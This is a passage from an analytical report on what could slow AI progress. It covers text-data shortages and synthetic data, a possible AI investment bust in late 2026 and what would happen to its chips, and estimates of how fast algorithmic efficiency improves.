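P is a constant that measures how easily a given training method overfits. To test their fuller formula against the older ones, they used each to choose a model for the same 500 million tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained those models. They scored the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
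|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann (repeats count as new text) | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Lovelace and colleagues found that the best use of spare compute was to train a larger model with fewer passes over the data, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scaling formula the earlier team started from, which had been fitted to someone else's training runs. When they refitted the formula to the earlier team's own runs, the two analyses agreed.

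*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the rule of four passes holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near Hoffmann's ratio, and that the best number of passes falls as model size and tokens per parameter increase. If that trend continues, the 3.9 passes in Nesov's 2031 model are too many. But *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which larger models did best with slightly more repetition when tokens per parameter stayed fixed.

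This evidence comes from far below frontier scale. The largest dataset that Lovelace and colleagues used had 6 billion distinct tokens, and Nesov's 200 trillion is over 30,000 times as large. It is also unclear whether their penalty should be applied to a sparse model's active parameters or to all of them. Nesov's 2031 model would have 48 trillion active parameters, or 0.24 per distinct token, compared with 4.4 for the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table, which suggests little overfitting. Counting all of its 1.4 quadrillion parameters gives 7 per distinct token, which suggests a lot of overfitting.

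### Spending compute to save text

A developer with spare compute can also change the training method. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) considers the case where text is fixed and compute is unlimited, so the developer can make more passes over the text, train a larger model or use stronger regularisation. Regularisation is any technique that discourages memorisation. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step.

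Lovelace and colleagues cut their overfitting constant P by about 70% by using weight decay at ten times the usual strength. With 500 million tokens and 3×10¹⁹ FLOP, perplexity fell from 18.2 to 16.6. Developers had no reason to use the stronger setting before, because it made models worse when text was plentiful. They may find other easy improvements like this, because for years nearly all researchers working on training assumed that fresh text was free. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) derives a recipe that accounts for the price of data, using smaller datasets and more passes as data gets more expensive.

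In Nesov's projection, the shortfall grows from 4.5-fold to 15-fold between 2028 and 2031. To stop it growing, these methods would have to cut the text needed for a given result by about a third every year. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about 60% a year, but nobody knows how much of that comes from using data better.

### Text written by models

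Models can produce enormous amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. They estimate that Common Crawl contains close to that many high-quality words in total. It is much less certain what a new model would learn from model-generated text.

The best-known worry is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, and found that the text grew more uniform and less realistic as information about the original human writing disappeared. Rare things go first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions some obscure fact, and that each new model trains only on 1,000 documents written by the last one, which mentions facts as often as it read them. The chance that none of the 1,000 documents includes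 the fact is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and once it has gone, no later model can recover it. After ten generations the chance that it has gone is about 84%.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic text to it. In the example, the fact can't vanish if every generation also trains on the original 1,000 documents. Developers have strong reasons to keep their human text, so a collapse that ruins frontier models seems unlikely. But a developer facing a shortage needs to know whether a trillion synthetic tokens can replace a trillion new human ones, and the paper doesn't show that they can.

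How well models can learn from text they generate probably depends on whether that text can be checked. For programming problems, a developer can keep only the solutions that work, so the remaining examples are better than the model's average output. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have trained recent reasoning models on millions of such self-generated solutions. They see a risk that errors build up over successive generations in creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses, where checking is hard or impossible. Researchers are trying to train separate models to check text in these areas, but as of early 2026 the approach was largely theoretical.

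A model can rewrite one textbook chapter as a dialogue, a summary and a set of exercises. A new model trained on these versions is probably less likely to memorise the wording, but the rewriting adds no facts beyond those in the chapter. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on carefully curated synthetic text have matched or beaten larger ones trained on web text. However, a small model can learn from text written by a stronger model, while a frontier model has no stronger model to learn from.

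The compute needed to write the text would be a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI considers a new model trained with ten times the compute of the older model that writes its text. Under Hoffmann's recipe, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2 ≈ 19 FLOP per token for each parameter of the older model. Writing a token normally takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI assumes that letting the older model reason step by step takes ten times as much compute, or 20 FLOP, and raises its output to the standard of the new model. Writing the text then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. At recent growth rates, a doubling of compute takes about six months. When Epoch AI made this estimate in 2024, it knew of no successful use of the technique at the scale of frontier pretraining.

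### Video, private messages and new writing

Estimates of how much training data images and video would add vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about how many tokens to count per picture. Epoch AI counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, these add about 400 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the web's text. Some models use 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the total would be 20 quadrillion. The higher total does not mean that a model would learn more, since the pictures are the same. Bengio and colleagues point out that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text.

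Epoch AI estimated that developers would have 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030, counting all types of media but no synthetic text. That would be enough for training runs of 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP. The top of the range assumes ten passes through the data and 100 tokens per image, and both assumptions now look optimistic for large models. Little research has tested whether training on video improves a model's performance on anything other than video, though some experiments have found that training on speech improves performance on text, and vice versa.

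According to Villalobos and colleagues, social networks hold about a quadrillion tokens of text, and messaging apps hold about the same amount. Training on all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously breach users' privacy. The text is also split between rival companies and is probably lower in quality than text on the open web. Paying people to write new text would be slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

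### Rare knowledge suffers first

More text helps a large model mainly with things that people seldom write about. If a topic comes up once in every trillion tokens, it appears about 200 times in Nesov's 200 trillion tokens. A larger cluster can get more out of those 200 passages, but it can't supply passages that nobody published. A text shortage would therefore show up first as slower gains in broad knowledge, such as knowledge of minor languages, obscure history and the practical skills used in trades and laboratories.

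Some of that knowledge matters for risk. A novice trying to make a biological weapon needs practical laboratory skill, and if little of it is in public text, a shortage could slow improvements in the help a chatbot can give. This would be only partial protection, because specialised biological models learn from genetic sequences, and Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that laboratories would produce 2–40 million terabytes of genomic data a year by 2025. A text shortage would have much less effect on programming, where answers can be checked, and on the skills behind cyberattacks.

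AI would already be more capable than it is today when the shortage began. By Nesov's figures, the largest models have enough data in 2026 but start to run short in 2027. The shortage would then last longer than one of power or chips, because companies can build more power plants and chip factories but have no similar way to increase the supply of human writing. Companies that own video sites, social networks or popular AI assistants would have an advantage, because their users keep supplying data that rivals can't collect.

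A better learning method could end the shortage at any time, and Ord thinks one can be found. Because compute would have kept growing in the meantime, a developer who found such a method could immediately use it on very large clusters. If the improvements came in small steps, like the stronger weight decay, the shortage would fade without a sudden jump.

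## A collapse in AI investment and the computers it would leave behind

A shortage of power, chips or text limits what AI developers can buy. In an investment bust they stop buying, even though the supply is there. People use words like "crash" for three different events:

- Spending on AI hardware stops growing but stays high.
- Spending falls.
- Companies fail, and their hardware passes to new owners.

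The first greatly slows the growth of compute. The second usually slows it further without reversing it, and the third may leave total compute unchanged. Share prices can also collapse without any of the three happening.

### When spending stops growing

Nesov has calculated how much a plateau in spending would slow down training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. With 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, its Abilene site should be about 160 times as fast, which works out at 3.55-fold growth a year. If that trend lasts from 2022 to 2028, the increase over six years is

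3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000.

Part of this growth comes from cheaper compute, because a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. The rest comes from bigger budgets, and Nesov doubts that they can keep growing at this pace until 2030 unless AI becomes far more profitable first. If budgets stop growing in 2028, only the factor of 1.4 is left, and another 2,000-fold increase takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years.

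Developers would need until about 2050 to repeat what they had done in six years.

Among several objections to the calculation, readers argued that chips are overpriced, so a slump could force NVIDIA to cut its prices. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so its products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make. Nesov replied that removing the margins on chips and servers would cut the cost of a whole training system by 60% at most. The same money would then buy 2.5 times as much, a one-time gain that saves less than three years. A lower estimate puts NVIDIA's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, in which case removing it would save less than one year.

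Another reader estimated compute growth from AI chip production instead of budgets. If production keeps growing 1.3-fold a year and the chips get 1.2 times better each year, compute grows 1.56-fold a year. Nesov thought this reasonable, because AI companies will probably get richer even during a long plateau. He pointed out that the largest technology companies were spending three to four times as much each year as the biggest projects of the dot-com boom had cost, after inflation. Letting budgets rise by 10% a year gives almost the same growth rate and brings the date forward to about 2045.

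A third objection, which points the other way, is that chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so chips may improve more slowly if sales stop growing.

| After 2028 | Growth in training compute, per year | Years for another 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The boom continues | ×3.55 | 6 |
| Budgets grow 10% a year | ×1.55 | 17 |
| Budgets stay flat, and chip margins disappear | ×1.4 after a 2.5-fold gain | 20 |
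| Budgets stay flat | ×1.4 | 23 |
| Budgets stay flat, and chips improve more slowly | ×1.2 | 42 |

Growth in every plateau case is far slower than in the boom, so the objections change the date but not the conclusion. The calculation covers only physical compute, and better algorithms would add to it. It also assumes that no new method makes AI much more valuable before the 2040s, though Nesov does not particularly expect that assumption to hold. He expects a painful crash in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base, rather than a smooth plateau.

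### When spending falls

Even a deep cut in spending would probably leave the world with more AI compute a year later, because most of the chips are new. If installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, 57% of it is less than a year old, so another year of purchases at a fraction of the old rate would still add a lot. In the next table, today's installed compute is set at 100, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and the cut happens immediately and lasts.

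| Spending on new chips | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 230 | 529 |
| Stays flat | 179 | 290 |
| Falls by half | 140 | 195 |
| Falls by 80% | 116 | 138 |
| Stops completely | 100 | 100 |

The table ignores retired chips, but at this growth rate chips more than five years old make up less than 2% of the total.

Factories would also keep delivering for some time. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has committed $390 billion to its suppliers, with $69 billion due by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following financial year. Nvidia might renegotiate some of these contracts in a slump, but its suppliers would resist.

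Frontier developers are in a weaker position than these totals suggest. A company like OpenAI rents much of its compute and pays for it partly with investors' money. If investors stop providing that money, the company has to give up chips, which other customers then use. Total compute can therefore rise while the largest training runs get smaller.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* reports that an index of semiconductor shares lost 14% in the month to 23 October. Shares in CoreWeave, the largest listed "neocloud" (a company that buys AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and rents them out), lost more than 38%.

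The fall got much worse in November. According to Fakti.bg's summary of an analysis in *The Wall Street Journal*, the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its peak, semiconductor shares were down 43% and Nvidia was down 48%. Some of Nvidia's loss may have had little to do with AI demand, because its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in mid-November. The company soon rehired him, but the rally that followed didn't last.

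Investors mainly doubted that revenue could catch up with spending. The research firm Gartner calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion by 2030, or 42% of that, and expects trillions of dollars in write-downs, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. There would be a shortfall even if investors gave up on the return. AI providers plan to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and a further $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, which is almost twice the forecast revenue, even without the cost of electricity. Chips bought in 2030 will still bring in revenue afterwards, but Gartner thinks revenue could reach the required level in 2032 at the earliest, and lenders may not wait that long.

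The strain showed first in the debt of the neoclouds. According to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had fallen so far by 25 November that a buyer would earn almost 18% a year if the company paid in full. The price of insurance against default had reached record highs for CoreWeave, Oracle and even Alphabet, Google's parent company. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Refinancing all of it at 18% would cost about $8.5 billion a year in interest, though the company doesn't pay that rate on its existing bonds.

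OpenAI's results then added to the worry. The company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if spread evenly over 2027–2030. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is in no immediate danger. But it can't meet those commitments without much higher revenue or new investors.

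OpenAI's suppliers depend on this money. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Because so much money moves between the same companies, a strong quarter at one of them is weaker evidence than usual of what outside customers will pay.

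Share prices are a poor guide to where AI investment is heading. Anthropic listed its shares at $83 in November. Within days they were trading well below that, but by 3 December they were 45% above the listing price. Neither the supply of chips nor demand for Anthropic's models changed that much in two weeks.

### Spending plans and cancelled projects

The largest buyers had not cut their total spending by early December. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that capital spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before.

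| Plan for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 |

Microsoft's $5 billion reduction came about because outside suppliers delivered late, not because it decided to buy less. The plans leave only about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as the third, but a single quarter without growth is not a bust when spending is at a record level.

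Companies also plan to spend more in 2027. Alphabet expects a significant increase, although it spent $9 billion more than it took in during the third quarter and its shares fell by over 10% after the results, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Bank of America's estimates of the hyperscalers' spending go as high as $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their operating cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Spending on that scale would depend on lenders being willing to fund it. Among the four companies in the table and Oracle, only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's spending from operating cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. The same article cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler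 to announce a spending cut within six months.

Orders for chips had not fallen either. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose 71% in a year to $60.1 billion, and its sales to neoclouds and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion. The second group accounts for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and includes the companies with the most trouble borrowing, so a cut in real orders would probably show up there first. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) says that, for now, companies that rent out chips report customers lined up for years, even as analysts trim their forecasts for the build-out.

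Growth in spending also overstates growth in compute. In *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, Chen (2026) calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent in the second quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Some of the difference went on rival chips, such as Google's own, which also provide compute. The rest paid for things like buildings and power equipment.

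There have been real cancellations at the level of single projects, and Microsoft has made several of them. A Chinese newspaper report, Securities Times' *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026), lists four:

- It let a rental of Oracle servers lapse because their Nvidia chips were too old.
- It decided against an expansion in Texas worth tens of billions of dollars, but kept its existing contract there.
- It withdrew from a letter of intent for 1.35 GW in West Virginia.
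- It cancelled a deal worth about $3 billion with the neocloud Nscale in England, because the site would not have grid power until the 2030s.

Microsoft managers were unhappy with the neoclouds' high prices and late deliveries, so these decisions look more like Microsoft becoming choosier than leaving the market. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers across the industry halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. Some of this was for political rather than financial reasons. After the November votes against data centres, *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (The Straits Times) forecasts that the build-out will continue more slowly and at higher cost. A company that can't get a permit can still spend its money elsewhere, unlike one that can't borrow.

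The evidence up to early December therefore shows a fall in AI shares and a debt problem among the neoclouds, but no investment bust. Companies sign contracts and schedule construction well before they pay, so the spending figures would be among the last to show a bust.

### Why the chips would keep running

When an AI company fails, its creditors take over its chips. They would lose money by switching them off, because nearly all the cost of a chip comes at the start. Suppose electricity costs $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so the electricity for one chip costs

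140 × $0.06 ÷ 72 ≈ $0.12 per hour.

Nesov estimates that such a rack costs about $4 million, or about $56,000 per chip, including its share of the building and equipment. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* says a chip may pay its way for only two to five years. Before interest, that cost comes to $1.27 per chip per hour over five years, or $3.17 over two.

Newkirk and colleagues used a market rent of $2.40 per chip-hour for chips that seem to use about a third less power than Blackwell ones. At that rent, the original buyer might make a profit or a loss, depending on how long the chips stay useful. But the rent is 20 times the electricity bill. If cooling, repairs and staff bring running costs to 35 cents an hour, the rent could fall by 85% before switching the chips off would save the owner money. A buyer who pays a tenth of the original price for a used chip and runs it for two more years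 needs only 67 cents an hour to break even, including running costs. The failed company, which paid full price, needed between $1.62 and $3.52.

Old chips lose value as new ones improve. If rents fall as fast as compute gets cheaper, a rent of $2.40 becomes 62 cents after four years and 45 cents after five, then drops below the 35 cents of running costs in the sixth year. A glut would push rents down faster at first, but the bust could later slow the decline because factories would be selling fewer new chips. A bust would also leave power to spare, which removes one reason for scrapping old chips early. In a boom, power is scarce, so companies want the fastest chips their grid connections can support.

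Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that AI workloads also wear chips out quickly. Chips in storage last longer but become obsolete just as fast. So the hardware left by a bust would be useful for perhaps three to six years, with fewer working chips each year.

### The comparison with fibre

The usual comparison is with the telecommunications crash. Companies put roughly $500 billion into networks in the late 1990s, but in 2001 only a few per cent of the fibre-optic cable in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others collapsed. Their cables kept working for decades, and investors who bought them very cheaply did well when internet traffic grew.

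Customers are using AI chips now, whereas most of the fibre had never carried any traffic. But the fibre could sit unused for ten years and still be useful when demand arrived, while nearly all the compute of 2026 would be worthless if AI spending took ten years to recover.

The buildings, grid connections and power plants are more like the fibre. They would outlast several generations of chips, and a developer with new chips could move into a finished site without years of waiting. Other customers might use some of the power lines in the meantime. Households could end up paying for the rest if utilities have no contracts that make data-centre owners cover the cost.

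### Who would own the compute

Most of the hardware would probably go to companies that are already large. Gartner predicts that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. The hyperscalers have other income, so they could buy chips and half-finished sites from failed rivals and hire their researchers. Kshirsagar doubts that a large supply of cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers compete with the hyperscalers, which can afford the latest hardware. As in a chip shortage, governments could keep track of fewer owners more easily, but each owner would have more power over everyone who needs compute.

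A government might take over a failing developer to protect its military suppliers or to keep the model's parameters away from foreign buyers. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, expects the US Federal Reserve to respond to a crash by supporting the financial system as a whole, which is different from taking over data centres. A state-owned developer could continue very large training runs that no investor would fund. Officials could require safety tests that a private company might skip, or they could keep the whole project secret.

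A crash in American shares might also narrow the gap in AI between the United States and China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks China is less exposed, because more of its investment goes into using AI in factories and public services than into frontier models. If she is right, a bust would slow the leading developers more than their nearest foreign rivals.

### Fewer frontier runs and more cheap compute

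The strongest reason to expect less danger from a bust is that fewer companies could afford frontier training. New dangerous abilities would arrive later, and a developer with one or two rivals has less reason to rush a release than one with six. This depends on the survivors being financially secure, because a company short of money has a strong motive to sell whatever it can. OpenAI, while missing its revenue targets, was preparing models for new markets, including cybersecurity. Such models may mostly help defenders, but a company under financial pressure is more likely to offer them widely before it understands how attackers could use them.

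Cheap chips would mostly help people who want to run or modify existing models. Kshirsagar may well be right that they can't catch up with the frontier, but an attacker doesn't need to. At 40% of peak speed, a Blackwell chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a training run the size of GPT-4's takes about 5.6 million chip-hours:

| Training run | Cost at $2.40 per chip-hour | Cost at $0.35 per chip-hour |
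|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2×10²⁵ FLOP) | $13 million | $2 million |
| Grok 4 (5×10²⁶ FLOP) | $330 million | $49 million |

The cheaper Grok 4 run would still occupy about 54,000 chips for three and a half months. A medium-sized country could arrange that, but a criminal group would have trouble finding that many chips without attracting attention. Modifying an open-weight model takes far less computing and already costs little, so the lower price would matter little. Groups that want to run many copies of a model for a long time, for example to search for software flaws, would see the biggest change. At 35 cents an hour, the same budget pays for almost seven times as many chips. Defenders and academic safety researchers would get the same discount, and many of them have been short of compute for years.

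A bust would leave less money for safety research at a time when compute was cheap. Many donors to this work hold much of their wealth in AI shares. If a foundation has 80% of its money in such shares and they fall by 60%, it loses 48% of its funds. AI companies also employ many safety researchers, who could be among the first laid off because they bring in no revenue directly. Some engineers who lost their jobs could move to safety work, but only if someone could pay them.

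Political attention could fade too, because many people would conclude that warnings about powerful AI had been part of the sales pitch. Goldman Sachs and other firms expect the next Congress to investigate model safety along with data centres and competition. But much of the pressure on AI companies in autumn 2026 came from voters angry about electricity bills and construction. If construction stopped, those voters would have less to complain about, even though the existing models would still be running.

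## How far better algorithms can replace missing compute

Developers who cannot get more compute can still improve their models with better algorithms and training data. Forecasters often assume that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, regardless of chip supply. Other estimates range from under twofold to about 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. Some evidence suggests that the improvements would slow if compute stopped growing.

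### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image test halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks.

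The threefold figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted scaling laws to over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with estimates of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold from a study of prices. But Anson Ho expresses doubts about his own 2024 result in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The fit assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

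In a later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

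e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

Small errors in k change this number a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

In the same study, frontier models gained 0.55 capability units a year, of which better algorithms and data contributed about 0.3. This suggests that if compute stopped growing but those improvements continued at the same rate, progress would run at a little over half its usual speed. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain enough that algorithms and data could account for anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of the gain.

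Most of these estimates leave out much of the improvement from post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training adds a further threefold gain each year. Ho guesses that the gain from all training combined is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

### Catching up is easier than leading

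The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher asks how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. For each score on a widely used index, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year in an average weighted by how reliable he judged each line to be.

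The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither number is precise. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer. Overall, Scher expected 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic still predicted that the compute needed to reach one score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year, so the two did not differ much about the speed of catching up.

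Followers can train a small model on the outputs of a leader's larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Followers also know that the ability is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so the 60-fold catch-up rate of followers doesn't mean that a frontier developer could make up for a 60-fold shortage of compute.

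| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

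### Some gains need growing compute

Much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from using a few good ideas at larger and larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 trend implies for 2012–2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

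The rest seems to come mostly from changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a small scale, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss. That ratio grew to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and, by extrapolation, to about 350 at those of 2023. The switch to the transformer and the move from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

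Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. A sparse transformer appears to get 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but only because developers keep training larger ones, and its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. If compute stopped growing, that annual gain would fall to zero. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise the next idea whose benefits grow with scale, because those benefits might not show up in small experiments.

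The extrapolation is the weak point, because it spans about five orders of magnitude in compute, a jump that Epoch AI's post calls "heroic". The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Ho also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of recipes and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. Together, the newest recipe and data improved compute efficiency 1.57-fold a year over the oldest. Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the collections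 were also selected from the same web archive, and developers can gain only so much by filtering a fixed archive. Gains from data would probably continue for some years in a shortage of chips, but they would be the first gains to stop in a shortage of text.

### A model in which algorithms slow down too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and assume that better algorithms come entirely from experiments, which need compute. Their model has four steps:

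1. A system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute.
2. Algorithmic efficiency improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
3. Over time, the growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.
4. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of total compute.

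In symbols,

horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × compute growth.

All growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth of compute means going from fourfold to twofold a year. γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and its estimated value is 0.454. r is the multiple in step 3, and the cited estimate for OpenAI is 0.95. With those values, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months if compute grows fourfold a year, which matches METR's trend for 2019–2025. If compute grows twofold a year, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months. A compute slowdown slows progress in two ways, because developers have less compute for training and find fewer ways to use it well.

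They tested the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Language models in the same family share their algorithms but use different amounts of compute, so their time horizons plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, with the same slope for both families. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the data, or 95% after they adjusted for language models trained with too much or too little text for their size.

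The fit is good, but the test covers only the half of the model that describes how time horizon changes with compute when the algorithms stay the same. It can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow if researchers had less compute. The line also flattened slightly at the top, which would make a slowdown in compute more damaging.

The forecast delay for month-long tasks, from 2029 to 2033, is based on OpenAI's spending projections as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Those dates are for 50% reliability; at 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers have to make more of the progress towards them after the slowdown begins. If returns flatten, as the test results suggest they might, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

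### What 2026 changes

The projection that AI would complete month-long tasks by 2029 without a slowdown now looks too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings more than the 12 hours METR measured in February 2026. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 167 hours in spring 2028. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time shortened to about four months in 2024, and at that pace AI would reach it in mid-2027. Either way, this would happen before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect, so most of the four-year delay disappears. Month-long tasks at 80% reliability are further off and could still come much later than the trend suggests.

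The faster doubling also fits the model poorly, because time horizons grew faster after 2023 even though growth in AI chip sales had slowed. Reasoning models may explain this, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain like that can hide a slowdown in compute for a year or two, but nobody can predict when the next such gain will come.

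The forecast drew on a news report that described a $350 billion computing bill for OpenAI. The company's commitments now total about $750 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. The larger sum would delay the slowdown only if OpenAI can pay it. Even then, the model depends on growth rates, so progress would still slow if spending were very high but flat.

### Whether AI researchers could make up the difference

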